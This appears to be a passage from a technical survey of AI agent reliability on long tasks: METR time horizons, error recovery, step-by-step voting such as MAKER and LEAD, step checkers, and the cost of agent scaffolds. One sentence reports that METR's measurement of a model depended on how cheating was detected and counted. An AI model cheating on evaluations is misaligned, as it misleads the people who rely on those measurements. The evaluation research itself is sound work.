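METR's data cannot establish that an agent becomes more reliable once it has got through the early part of a task, because they compare different tasks of different lengths and do not record when in a run the agent went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling overall failure rate, even if the rate on each task stayed constant. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour half-life on half of its tasks and a one-hour half-life on the rest. It fails 28% of all tasks in the first hour, but only 10% of those still going in the fifth, because most of the remaining tasks are easy.

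On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success per run, only about 3% would have the same result all six times, so chance alone doesn't explain this split. Rerunning GPT-5 on the tasks it always failed would probably achieve little, for the same reason that repeated sampling levels off.

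Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with treating minutes as steps. Using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, they estimated how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. If the failure rate per minute were constant, however, an agent that completed half of all three-minute tasks would complete only one in a thousand thirty-minute tasks. They also had to allow for correlation between runs of the same model on the same task.

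These objections affect whether an agent should hand its job to a fresh call partway through. If the agent becomes more reliable as it works, the handoff loses that advantage. If the curve instead comes from a mixture of tasks, the handoff loses nothing, and after a mistake the fresh call may do better because it does not see the faulty history.

#### The latest measurements

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated older models' time horizons on a larger set of tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

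| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals are wide because the set contained few tasks that the newest models could not do. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. It later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

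METR's newest time horizon update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. In one test, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

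The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, as METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating.

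Work outside a benchmark may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures from inside two AI companies. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from another index, which could account for part of the gap. But METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used.

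### Recovery from mistakes

The running-sum experiment counts a run as failed after any mistake, even if the model later corrects it. Someone fixing a bug can make a wrong edit, see a test fail and undo the edit. If an agent notices and repairs a share q of its wrong steps before they do any harm, then

success after n steps = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))^n

For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right:

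| Share of errors repaired | 50% horizon | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 50% | 138 steps | 8% |
| 90% | 693 steps | 61% |
| 99% | 6,931 steps | 95% |

If the weak model repairs nine in ten of its errors, the effect is the same as a tenfold lower error rate, and it matches the strong model in the earlier comparison. Over 500 steps the agent makes about five mistakes, so even if each repair takes twenty extra calls, the run needs only about 20% more calls. But a strong model can repair its mistakes too, so the weak model catches up only if it repairs a larger share.

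If an agent can return to old mistakes at any time, success no longer decays towards zero at all. Suppose it goes wrong with probability e on each step while its work is sound, and puts things right with probability r on each step while it is not. Over a long run, the chance that its work is sound at any given moment settles at

r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 5%, the formula gives 83%, whether the task takes 500 steps or 5,000. If self-conditioning cut r to 1%, the result would be 50%. The formula applies only to mistakes the agent can undo, such as a bad edit to a file that has a backup. It doesn't cover irreversible ones, such as sending an email by mistake.

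Recovery also depends on noticing the mistake, and research tasks offer few signals as clear as a failing test. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for information and wrote answers. Experts, helped by language models, divided each run into stages and marked the harmful errors.

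At least one uncorrected error affected the path to the answer in 67.7% of the runs. This figure excludes failed searches, abandoned guesses and mistakes from which the agent recovered. Calculating a recovery rate would also require a count of the repaired mistakes. Uncorrected errors did not always prevent success, since 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one.

Agents made errors much more often when making decisions and writing the final answer than when searching, though searching took up much of their work. In failed runs, the first error tended to come either very early or very late. Agents often adopted a claim without enough evidence and later treated it as established. The most common fault, a gap in the evidence, was less closely associated with failure than rarer ones such as skipping a check or settling on one candidate too soon. Extra checks would therefore probably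 help more if the scaffold ran them when an agent commits to a claim, rather than spreading them equally over every search.

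## Correcting errors at each step by voting and checking

A scaffold can also settle each step before starting the next by asking the model several times and keeping the answer that wins the vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this method with a small, cheap model to complete more than a million dependent steps without a mistake.

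The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 with 20. Models asked to write out the whole solution in one response had usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

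### MAKER as an algorithm

For every move, the scaffold does the following:

1. It sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. If the response is too long or breaks the required format, the scaffold throws it away and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.
3. Otherwise the response counts as one vote for that exact move and position.
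4. Voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The scaffold makes that move and puts the new position into the next prompt.

No call sees the earlier responses, so old mistakes in the text cannot encourage new ones.

To see how reliable a vote is, suppose each response is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong responses agree with one another. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, which gives

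chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 with a single vote and 729 to 1 with a lead of three.

A task of s steps needs all s votes to go right. Raising the formula to the power s, setting the result equal to a target success rate t and solving for k gives

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

For the 20-disk puzzle and a target of 95%:

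| Chance that one response is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 97.6% |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 95.9% |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), where k is the required lead and p is the accuracy of a single vote. The success rates exceed 95% because k has to be a whole number, and changing it by one can greatly change the success rate. At 99.9% accuracy, a system that required a lead of two votes instead of three would finish the puzzle only 35% of the time.

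Voting at each step changes how weak and strong models compare on long tasks. Without voting, a model that gets 99% of steps right would need thousands of complete runs of a 1,000-step task to match one run by a model that gets 99.9% right. If the weaker model is called on each step until one answer leads by three votes, it completes all 1,000 steps 99.9% of the time, with about three times as many calls. The stronger model without voting completes them 37% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent.

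### The cost of larger steps

Each extra vote in the required lead allows about p/(1 − p) times as many steps at the same success rate, where p is the probability that a single vote is correct. At 99% accuracy, that factor is 99. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows as s ln s. Votes on the same step can run in parallel, so the elapsed time need only grow in proportion to s.

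Voting works much less well when each call covers many steps, because two responses count as agreeing only if they match at every step. At 99% accuracy, most responses covering 100 steps contain an error, and most of those differ from one another, so the scaffold waits a long time for votes that match. Meyerson and colleagues derive this approximate cost for calls of m steps each:

total cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

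where c is the cost of generating one step. The term p^(m−1) makes the cost grow exponentially with m. For the 20-disk puzzle at 99% accuracy, the total rises by 9% with ten steps per call, doubles with 100, and is 113 times as high with 500.

The formula does not show that one step per call is always cheapest. It sets the cost of a ten-step call at ten times that of a one-step call, although each call reads the same instructions only once. If the instructions are long, reading them a tenth as often could easily save more than 9%. The formula also assumes that a model is equally accurate however the scaffold divides the work.

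### The million-step run

Before the full run of a million steps, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random samples of steps and projected what each would cost at a 95% success rate. Of the OpenAI models they compared, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest token price and o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, was cheaper still, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because they found the open model's hosting service less reliable. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even without errors, because one call to it per step costs more than several calls to the small model.

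They also tested whether the errors were independent by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps. No step went wrong both times. The model's error rate was about one in a thousand, so if it always failed on the same steps, roughly ten would have gone wrong in both runs. The test could still have missed a small number of hard steps, because zero repeats in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

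The full run required a lead of three votes and finished with no errors. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, so nearly all the cost came from those rounds.

Some errors were correlated. If they had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they allowed long responses and repaired faulty formatting, and fewer when they discarded long or badly formatted responses. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. The format check also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, so it partly checked the answer as well as the format.

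Step 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. The prompt lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, and on this step the model often read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk on a peg whose top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 there, which is illegal. Some responses wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. The right answer eventually won, but a few lines of code to check whether a move was legal would have rejected both wrong answers immediately.

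### Conditions for voting

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model its strategy in every prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. Each call therefore had to apply a simple rule to a short description and write out the result. The description contained everything the next call needed, there was one right answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched.

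The steps were also about equally hard, and the right answer was more common than any wrong one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 1.7%.

Towers of Hanoi suits voting because the errors models make on it are mostly random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a version with shuffled disk labels and found that their failures were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors. It found no sign that reasoning itself had broken down.

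Voting can help much less with judgements about meaning. Suppose that, to finish fixing the clock bug, a model has to decide whether each of 300 places in the code assumes that a day has 24 hours. At 99% accuracy, a single pass gets all 300 right 5% of the time. If errors were independent, voting until one answer led by two would raise that to 97%. But if the votes were as strongly correlated as the repeated verdicts that Li and Hai collected, the second vote would usually repeat the first one's mistake, and the success rate would hardly change.

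#### "A short program solves the puzzle"

A program of a few lines can print all 1,048,575 moves at almost no cost. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that models which fail to write out the moves can write a function that generates them. Before MAKER appeared, *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (Brooker, 2025) argued that the more important question is whether systems built with language models can solve such puzzles, and that such systems had been able to for several generations of models.

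Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to measure how far a model's own execution can be extended, and a puzzle with known answers makes every error visible. They also respond to the complaint that real work tolerates some mistakes. They argue that ruling out all errors exposes problems that a more lenient test would miss, and that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any errors.

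These replies justify the experiment, but they don't show that voting is the right design for such tasks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that on several synthetic tasks that require tracking a changing state, models were 77% to 95% accurate when they passed the work to a tool and 17% to 45% accurate when they reasoned in writing.

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, measured the effect of giving only part of a model's job to ordinary code, using a system that edits 3D scenes from plain English requests. The model did everything in one condition, while in the other a program identified the objects the request meant and, when the operation was unambiguous, chose that too. The table shows results on 88 requests for the smallest and strongest of the nine models tested.

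| | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, model alone | 0.5B with program | Claude Fable 5.1, model alone | Fable 5.1 with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All requests | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The small model almost caught up because the program did most of the work that the model had been worse at. But the program's own mistakes affected every model. Fable had always chosen the right operation when working alone, but lost 14 points when the program chose for it. The test covers one application by one author and requires people to label the objects in the scene beforehand.

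Voting is therefore most useful for steps that no program can do, that a model usually gets right, and whose answers are short enough to check for matches.

#### "The hard part is dividing the task"

Readers on Hacker News objected that people had divided the paper's task into steps, and that dividing a task is often harder than carrying out the pieces. One said that in practice, a model dividing up the third part of a job may not know what the first part will change, so it writes instructions that no longer fit by the time another call follows them. Voting on each instruction would not help, since each may be carried out perfectly.

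Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and took the steps as given. They propose using votes to choose how to divide the problem as well. In a preliminary version, some calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, this system scored 100% on multiplying five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. Multiplication has well-known ways of being split up, though, so the result is weak evidence about jobs where nobody knows how to divide the work. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, the company behind most of the research, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

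### When a few steps are much harder

Step-by-step voting failed on a puzzle with fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the optimal strategy and had OpenAI's o4-mini solve the puzzle one step per call.

| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | Tokens per solution at n = 12 |
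|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| Voting with a lead of three | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

Most steps had an error rate close to zero, but starting at n = 12, a few were wrong more than half the time, and the wrong answers were consistent. In the worst cases, o4-mini dropped one piece while copying a long row of identical letters. Disks in Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them much easier to copy.

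Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, takes n votes on each step and accepts the answer if they are unanimous. If they aren't, the scaffold prompts the model to write out eight steps at once, both from the current position and from the position one step earlier. A sequence from the earlier position counts only if it begins with the move that the scaffold has already made. Each valid sequence counts as one vote on the disputed step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

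Combining sequences from different starting points helps because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, the model was right half the time when that step came first in its response, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Giving each call as little context as possible protects it from earlier errors but also removes information that can help it avoid new ones. When Pushkin and Abbé stopped combining sequences from different starting points, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero.

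The method used more than four times as many tokens as voting in these tests. Another weakness is that the first round of votes was sometimes unanimous and wrong on the largest puzzles. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé had to sample 70 votes per step to reveal the disagreement, raising the total to 43.5 million tokens, 21 times as many as ordinary voting.

A cheaper remedy may be to have a program count the pieces on each board. A board with a missing piece has the wrong length, so the program could reject it and ask the model again, as MAKER's format check does with missing disks. This would work wherever the model sometimes gets the step right, even if most of its answers are wrong. Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear whether MAKER's red-flagging would catch such consistent errors, and left it out of their comparison. Different models also had trouble with largely different steps,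 so a second model could break some of the deadlocks.

### Checks in place of votes

Voting requires matching answers, but an agent often has several good next steps, such as reading the date-conversion function or writing a failing test. The scaffold then needs a way to judge the candidates.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues give conditions under which their committee of critics and comparators can do this over a whole task. A good step is one that keeps a correct result reachable and brings the work closer to it, and there may be more than one at any point. At every point the system reaches, the model must have a reasonable chance of proposing a good step, and the judge must prefer it to a bad one more often than not. If the chance of choosing a bad step is at most ε at every step, the chance of failing over L steps is at most L × ε, even if errors at different steps are related.

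A 1,000-step task with a 5% allowance for failure therefore needs a failure rate of at most 0.005% per step. As in MAKER, the number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of the task's length, but the judge's accuracy matters much more. Going from one decision to 1,000 adds about 22 votes per pair of candidates when the judge's edge over chance, σ, is 0.40, the comparator's average on hard mathematics problems. It adds about 2,160 when σ is 0.04, as it was for the weak judge of software patches. A test that works only on finished code may also not help choose between intermediate steps.

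In a theory borrowed from error-correcting codes, correcting errors also depends on what the checks cover. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models a task as a set of true-or-false claims, with checks that each cover a few of them. Agents may abstain, checks may return nothing and messages may get lost. Suppose one test covers the parsing, conversion and display of a date. In this model, a pass confirms that all three work, but a failure identifies the faulty part only if the other two are already known to work.

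Some groups of claims can remain unresolved no matter how many more rounds the agents run, because every check that touches the group covers at least two unresolved claims. The remedy is to add a check aimed at that group. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that a check never confirms a false claim, and they don't model correlated failures, so their results apply better to proof checkers than to model judges.

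#### Step scorers and search

A *step scorer*, often called a process reward model, is trained to rate each step of a solution as it appears. *Beam search* uses these ratings to choose several partial solutions to continue. For example, the scaffold might keep four, generate four possible next steps for each, score all sixteen results and keep the best four. *Tree search* can also return to a branch it had set aside. Both methods avoid finishing attempts that have already gone wrong, but a scoring error can make them discard the only good branch. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good branch, the chance that one remains after twenty rounds is only 36%.

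*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) made the best-known early case for this approach, using Google's PaLM 2 on mathematics problems. Beam search beat choosing the best of n complete answers when little computation was used, but lost its advantage with much more, as it began to favor steps the scorer had overrated. Extra computation at test time helped on easy and medium problems, while a larger model was a better use of computation on the hardest. PaLM 2 is long out of date, and current reasoning models try out and reject steps within a single call.

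#### Checking a coding agent's actions

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested step checks on a current type of agent. They ran the MiniMax-M2.7 model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At chosen steps the agent proposed several actions instead of one, and a judge picked the action to execute. Their preliminary experiments varied where this happened:

| Steps at which a judge chose the action | Share of steps checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
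|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Closing phase of the run only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |
| Most steps, judged by a 4-billion-parameter model | 89% | 76.0% | 1.28× |

These results cannot establish that the last few steps are the ones worth checking, because every row except the first comes from a single run, and the agent without any checks varied by about 1.4 points from run to run, more than the largest gain in the table. The cost of 1.29 also leaves out the 27-billion-parameter model that identified the closing phase.

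The main experiment is stronger evidence. Zou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action the agent proposed. The agent carried out high-scoring actions, but when an action scored low, it proposed alternatives and the same model chose among them. All results below except the last row are averages over repeated runs.

| | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
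|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Agent's own model judges every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Agent's own model picks one of three full runs | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Small trained checker, under 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |
| Perfect choice among three full runs | 82.2% | 3.00× | 80.6% | 3.00× |

The trained checker raised each agent's score by about 1.7 points and its cost by roughly a tenth. The DeepSeek result is the fairer test, because Zou and colleagues set the checker's threshold for MiniMax using a subset of the benchmark's tasks and did not adjust it for DeepSeek. The cost figures exclude both running the small model and training it, for which GPT-5.6 graded 30,000 actions. Three complete runs still contained far more correct patches than any of the judges recovered, so a developer with a reliable test suite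 would do better to spend the money on complete runs.

Checking more steps often made results worse. On 202 tasks with variable outcomes, the agent solved 68.5% alone, 72.3% when one version of the trained checker intervened at 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when that checker intervened at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the checker was trained on clearly different actions, while an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly. Checking every step also shortened the runs, from 46 steps to about 39 when MiniMax judged its own actions, but this saved much less than the checks cost.

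In another variant, Zou and colleagues told MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. MiniMax then solved only about 70% of the tasks, apparently because producing alternatives disrupted how it explored the code before starting the repair.

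## Complete agents compared on equal budgets

An agent loop costs more than its number of steps suggests, because a language model keeps no memory between calls. To let it continue, the scaffold sends the whole history again at every step, including the files the model has read, the commands it has given and their results. If the first prompt has c tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history, then over n steps the model reads

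total input = n × c + a × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent fixes the clock bug in 100 steps, starting with a 10,000-token prompt and adding 1,000 tokens per step. The last prompt is 109,000 tokens long, but the model reads 5.95 million tokens across all 100 steps. Doubling the number of steps would raise that total to 21.9 million. At Haiku 5.5's list prices, the input tokens alone cost 97 cents for 100 steps. Almost half of that is for the last nine steps, whose prompts exceed 100,000 tokens. An attempt that makes a single call to Fable 5.2 costs 88 cents, even though Fable's tokens cost up to eighty times as much as Haiku's.

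*Prompt caching*, a discount on text the provider has stored from an earlier request, reduces this cost. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price and storing them is free, the cost of reading for the 100 steps falls from 97 cents to 11 cents, most of which still pays for rereading old text.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured these costs on SWE-bench Verified for eight models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they studied more closely, reading cached input was the largest expense in every phase, from setup to the final summary. The jumps in cost came from steps that added new input, such as opening a file or running the tests.

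### Price per finished task

In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of the tokens were input, so output prices had little effect on the total cost. The benchmark's tokens would cost about $12 at Haiku 4.5's list prices, $35 at Sonnet 4.6's and $57 at Opus 4.8's, before any savings from caching.

Models differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved, so the extra tokens did not come from attempting harder problems. All eight models tended to use more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. A developer pays for failed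 tasks too, so the useful figure is the total bill divided by the number of tasks solved.

The cost of a single run is hard to predict. On average, the most expensive of four runs with the same model and task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases costs differed by a factor of 30. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a much smaller spread of 1.34-fold when it reran identical coding tasks, so the factor of 30 is probably rare. When Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their own token use, the predictions were too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use.

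Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Hard runs may simply cost more, so these results don't prove that stopping an expensive run early would save money without losing solutions. They do suggest that repeated edits to one file are a reasonable signal for a scaffold to monitor.

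Paying for more work within a run can raise an agent's score. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software design, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.274 out of 1 at its "high" effort setting, at $0.47 per task. At the "max" setting it scored 0.447, the best result of any agent, at about ten times the cost. There is also a limit to what pooling agents could achieve on this benchmark, because 35.6% of its grading criteria were not met by any of the 23 agents.

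### Contest problems: independent attempts win

Dong and Shigida, whose rule for dividing a budget between solvers appeared earlier, also compared three complete designs. They used 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, all published after the models they tested. One limit allowed $2 per problem and another allowed 50 model calls. The designs were:

- independent attempts, each a single call that returned a complete program
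- one run of SWE-agent, an agent loop with a terminal for writing, running and debugging code
- three separate SWE-agent runs, each with a third of the money

The independent attempts solved more problems than either agent design at every budget, on easy, medium and hard contests. They also solved more when Dong and Shigida counted calls instead of dollars, so the cost of rereading the history cannot fully explain the gap. A model classified the agents' failures, and the most common was an algorithm that was too slow. Other agents kept adjusting an approach that could not work, or focused on side issues.

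Rereading did make the agents compare less well with direct calls. On one problem that Dong and Shigida studied closely, the cost of a run grew almost with the square of the number of calls. To be worth buying, an agent run that costs as much as x direct calls has to be more likely to succeed than at least one of those x calls. Claude Sonnet 4 solved that problem in just under 30% of direct calls. At 30%, an agent run costing as much as ten calls would have to succeed more than 97% of the time. The same reasoning gives a best length for each agent run, after which the scaffold should stop it and start a new one.

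A free contest judge, close to an oracle verifier, decided which attempts counted, and the design with the most attempts benefited most from it. Without such a judge, a developer would have to pick one of up to fifty programs, while the agent could still test its own program in the terminal. Dong and Shigida also tested only one agent framework, and they do not extend the result to software engineering, where an agent has to navigate a repository.

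Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported a similar, older result in *AI Agents That Matter*. They re-ran three elaborate coding agents from the GPT-4 period on HumanEval's short programming tasks and compared them with a simple loop. Whenever the model's program failed the example tests, the loop called the model again, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. The loop's accuracy was not significantly different from the best agent's, but two of the agents cost over 50% more than the loop and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues warned that planning and debugging might still help on harder tasks.

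### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested harder tasks with much larger budgets. In their main experiment, at the UK AI Security Institute, they ran six models on five benchmarks, with models ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They also included existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models.

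Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved the answer. A run also ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

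McFadyen and colleagues then used the same runs to ask how best to divide a fixed number of tokens. The table compares one long run at each benchmark's full budget with ten runs a tenth as long, averaged over the models. The ten runs count as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Persistent environment | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
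| HealthBench (medical advice) | No | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | No | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Yes | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | Yes | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Yes | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

A persistent environment keeps files and other results from one step to the next. Agents have to explore such an environment before they can do anything useful in it, so ten short runs repeat that exploration ten times. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget across several runs helped only once each run had over two million tokens. A question from Humanity's Last Exam requires no exploration, so little is lost by starting a new attempt from scratch.

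The large gains in the first two rows are hard to achieve in practice. In both benchmarks, a model marks the answers using grading material, and a person asking for medical advice has no such grader. The software tasks come with tests that a developer could use to pick out a good run, but ten runs gained only 3 to 6 points there. Parallel runs therefore helped most where a developer is least likely to have a reliable verifier.

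Feedback made a similar difference within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit again added 25.2 points when it was told whether it was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't told. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. On most benchmarks, runs that never found the answer usually ended because the model was repeating itself, with much of the budget unused.

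#### Newer models use long runs better

Raising the budget from a commonly used level to the full one added about 12 points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.3 on TerminalBench and 0.3 each on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally continued to improve.

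The benefit of splitting the budget shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench too. The trend comes from six models, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, but it fits earlier results from RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks. Agents of the time generally scored higher on RE-Bench when a fixed number of hours was split into many short runs, with the best one counting, than into a few long ones.

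### The effect of the scaffold

Two agents with the same model and budget can perform very differently. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions for AI assistants, three times each. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that can send the answer back. In the third, the model writes a full plan, then carries it out in a fresh call. The table shows results for the 86 harder questions, leaving out runs that an error in Anthropic's interface cut short.

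| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Cost per correct answer, best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 50.7% | $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | $0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | $0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 86.0% | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 82.2% | $0.29 |

Changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, about three times the 9-point gap between it and Sonnet when each used its best scaffold. Even with its best scaffold, Haiku did not beat the worst score of any stronger model, though it came within two points of Sonnet's worst. The gap was wider on the easier questions, where Haiku's best score was 48% and the lowest score of any other model was 66%.

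With each model in its best scaffold, a Haiku attempt cost about 28 cents and a Gemini attempt 20 cents, because Haiku used almost five times as many tokens. Two Haiku attempts would cost 56 cents, slightly less than the 63 cents for one Opus attempt. If the two attempts were independent and a perfect verifier chose between them, they would succeed at most 76% of the time, compared with 84% for Opus. All these costs were calculated from token counts and list prices, not taken from bills, and every model ran with its long reasoning turned off.

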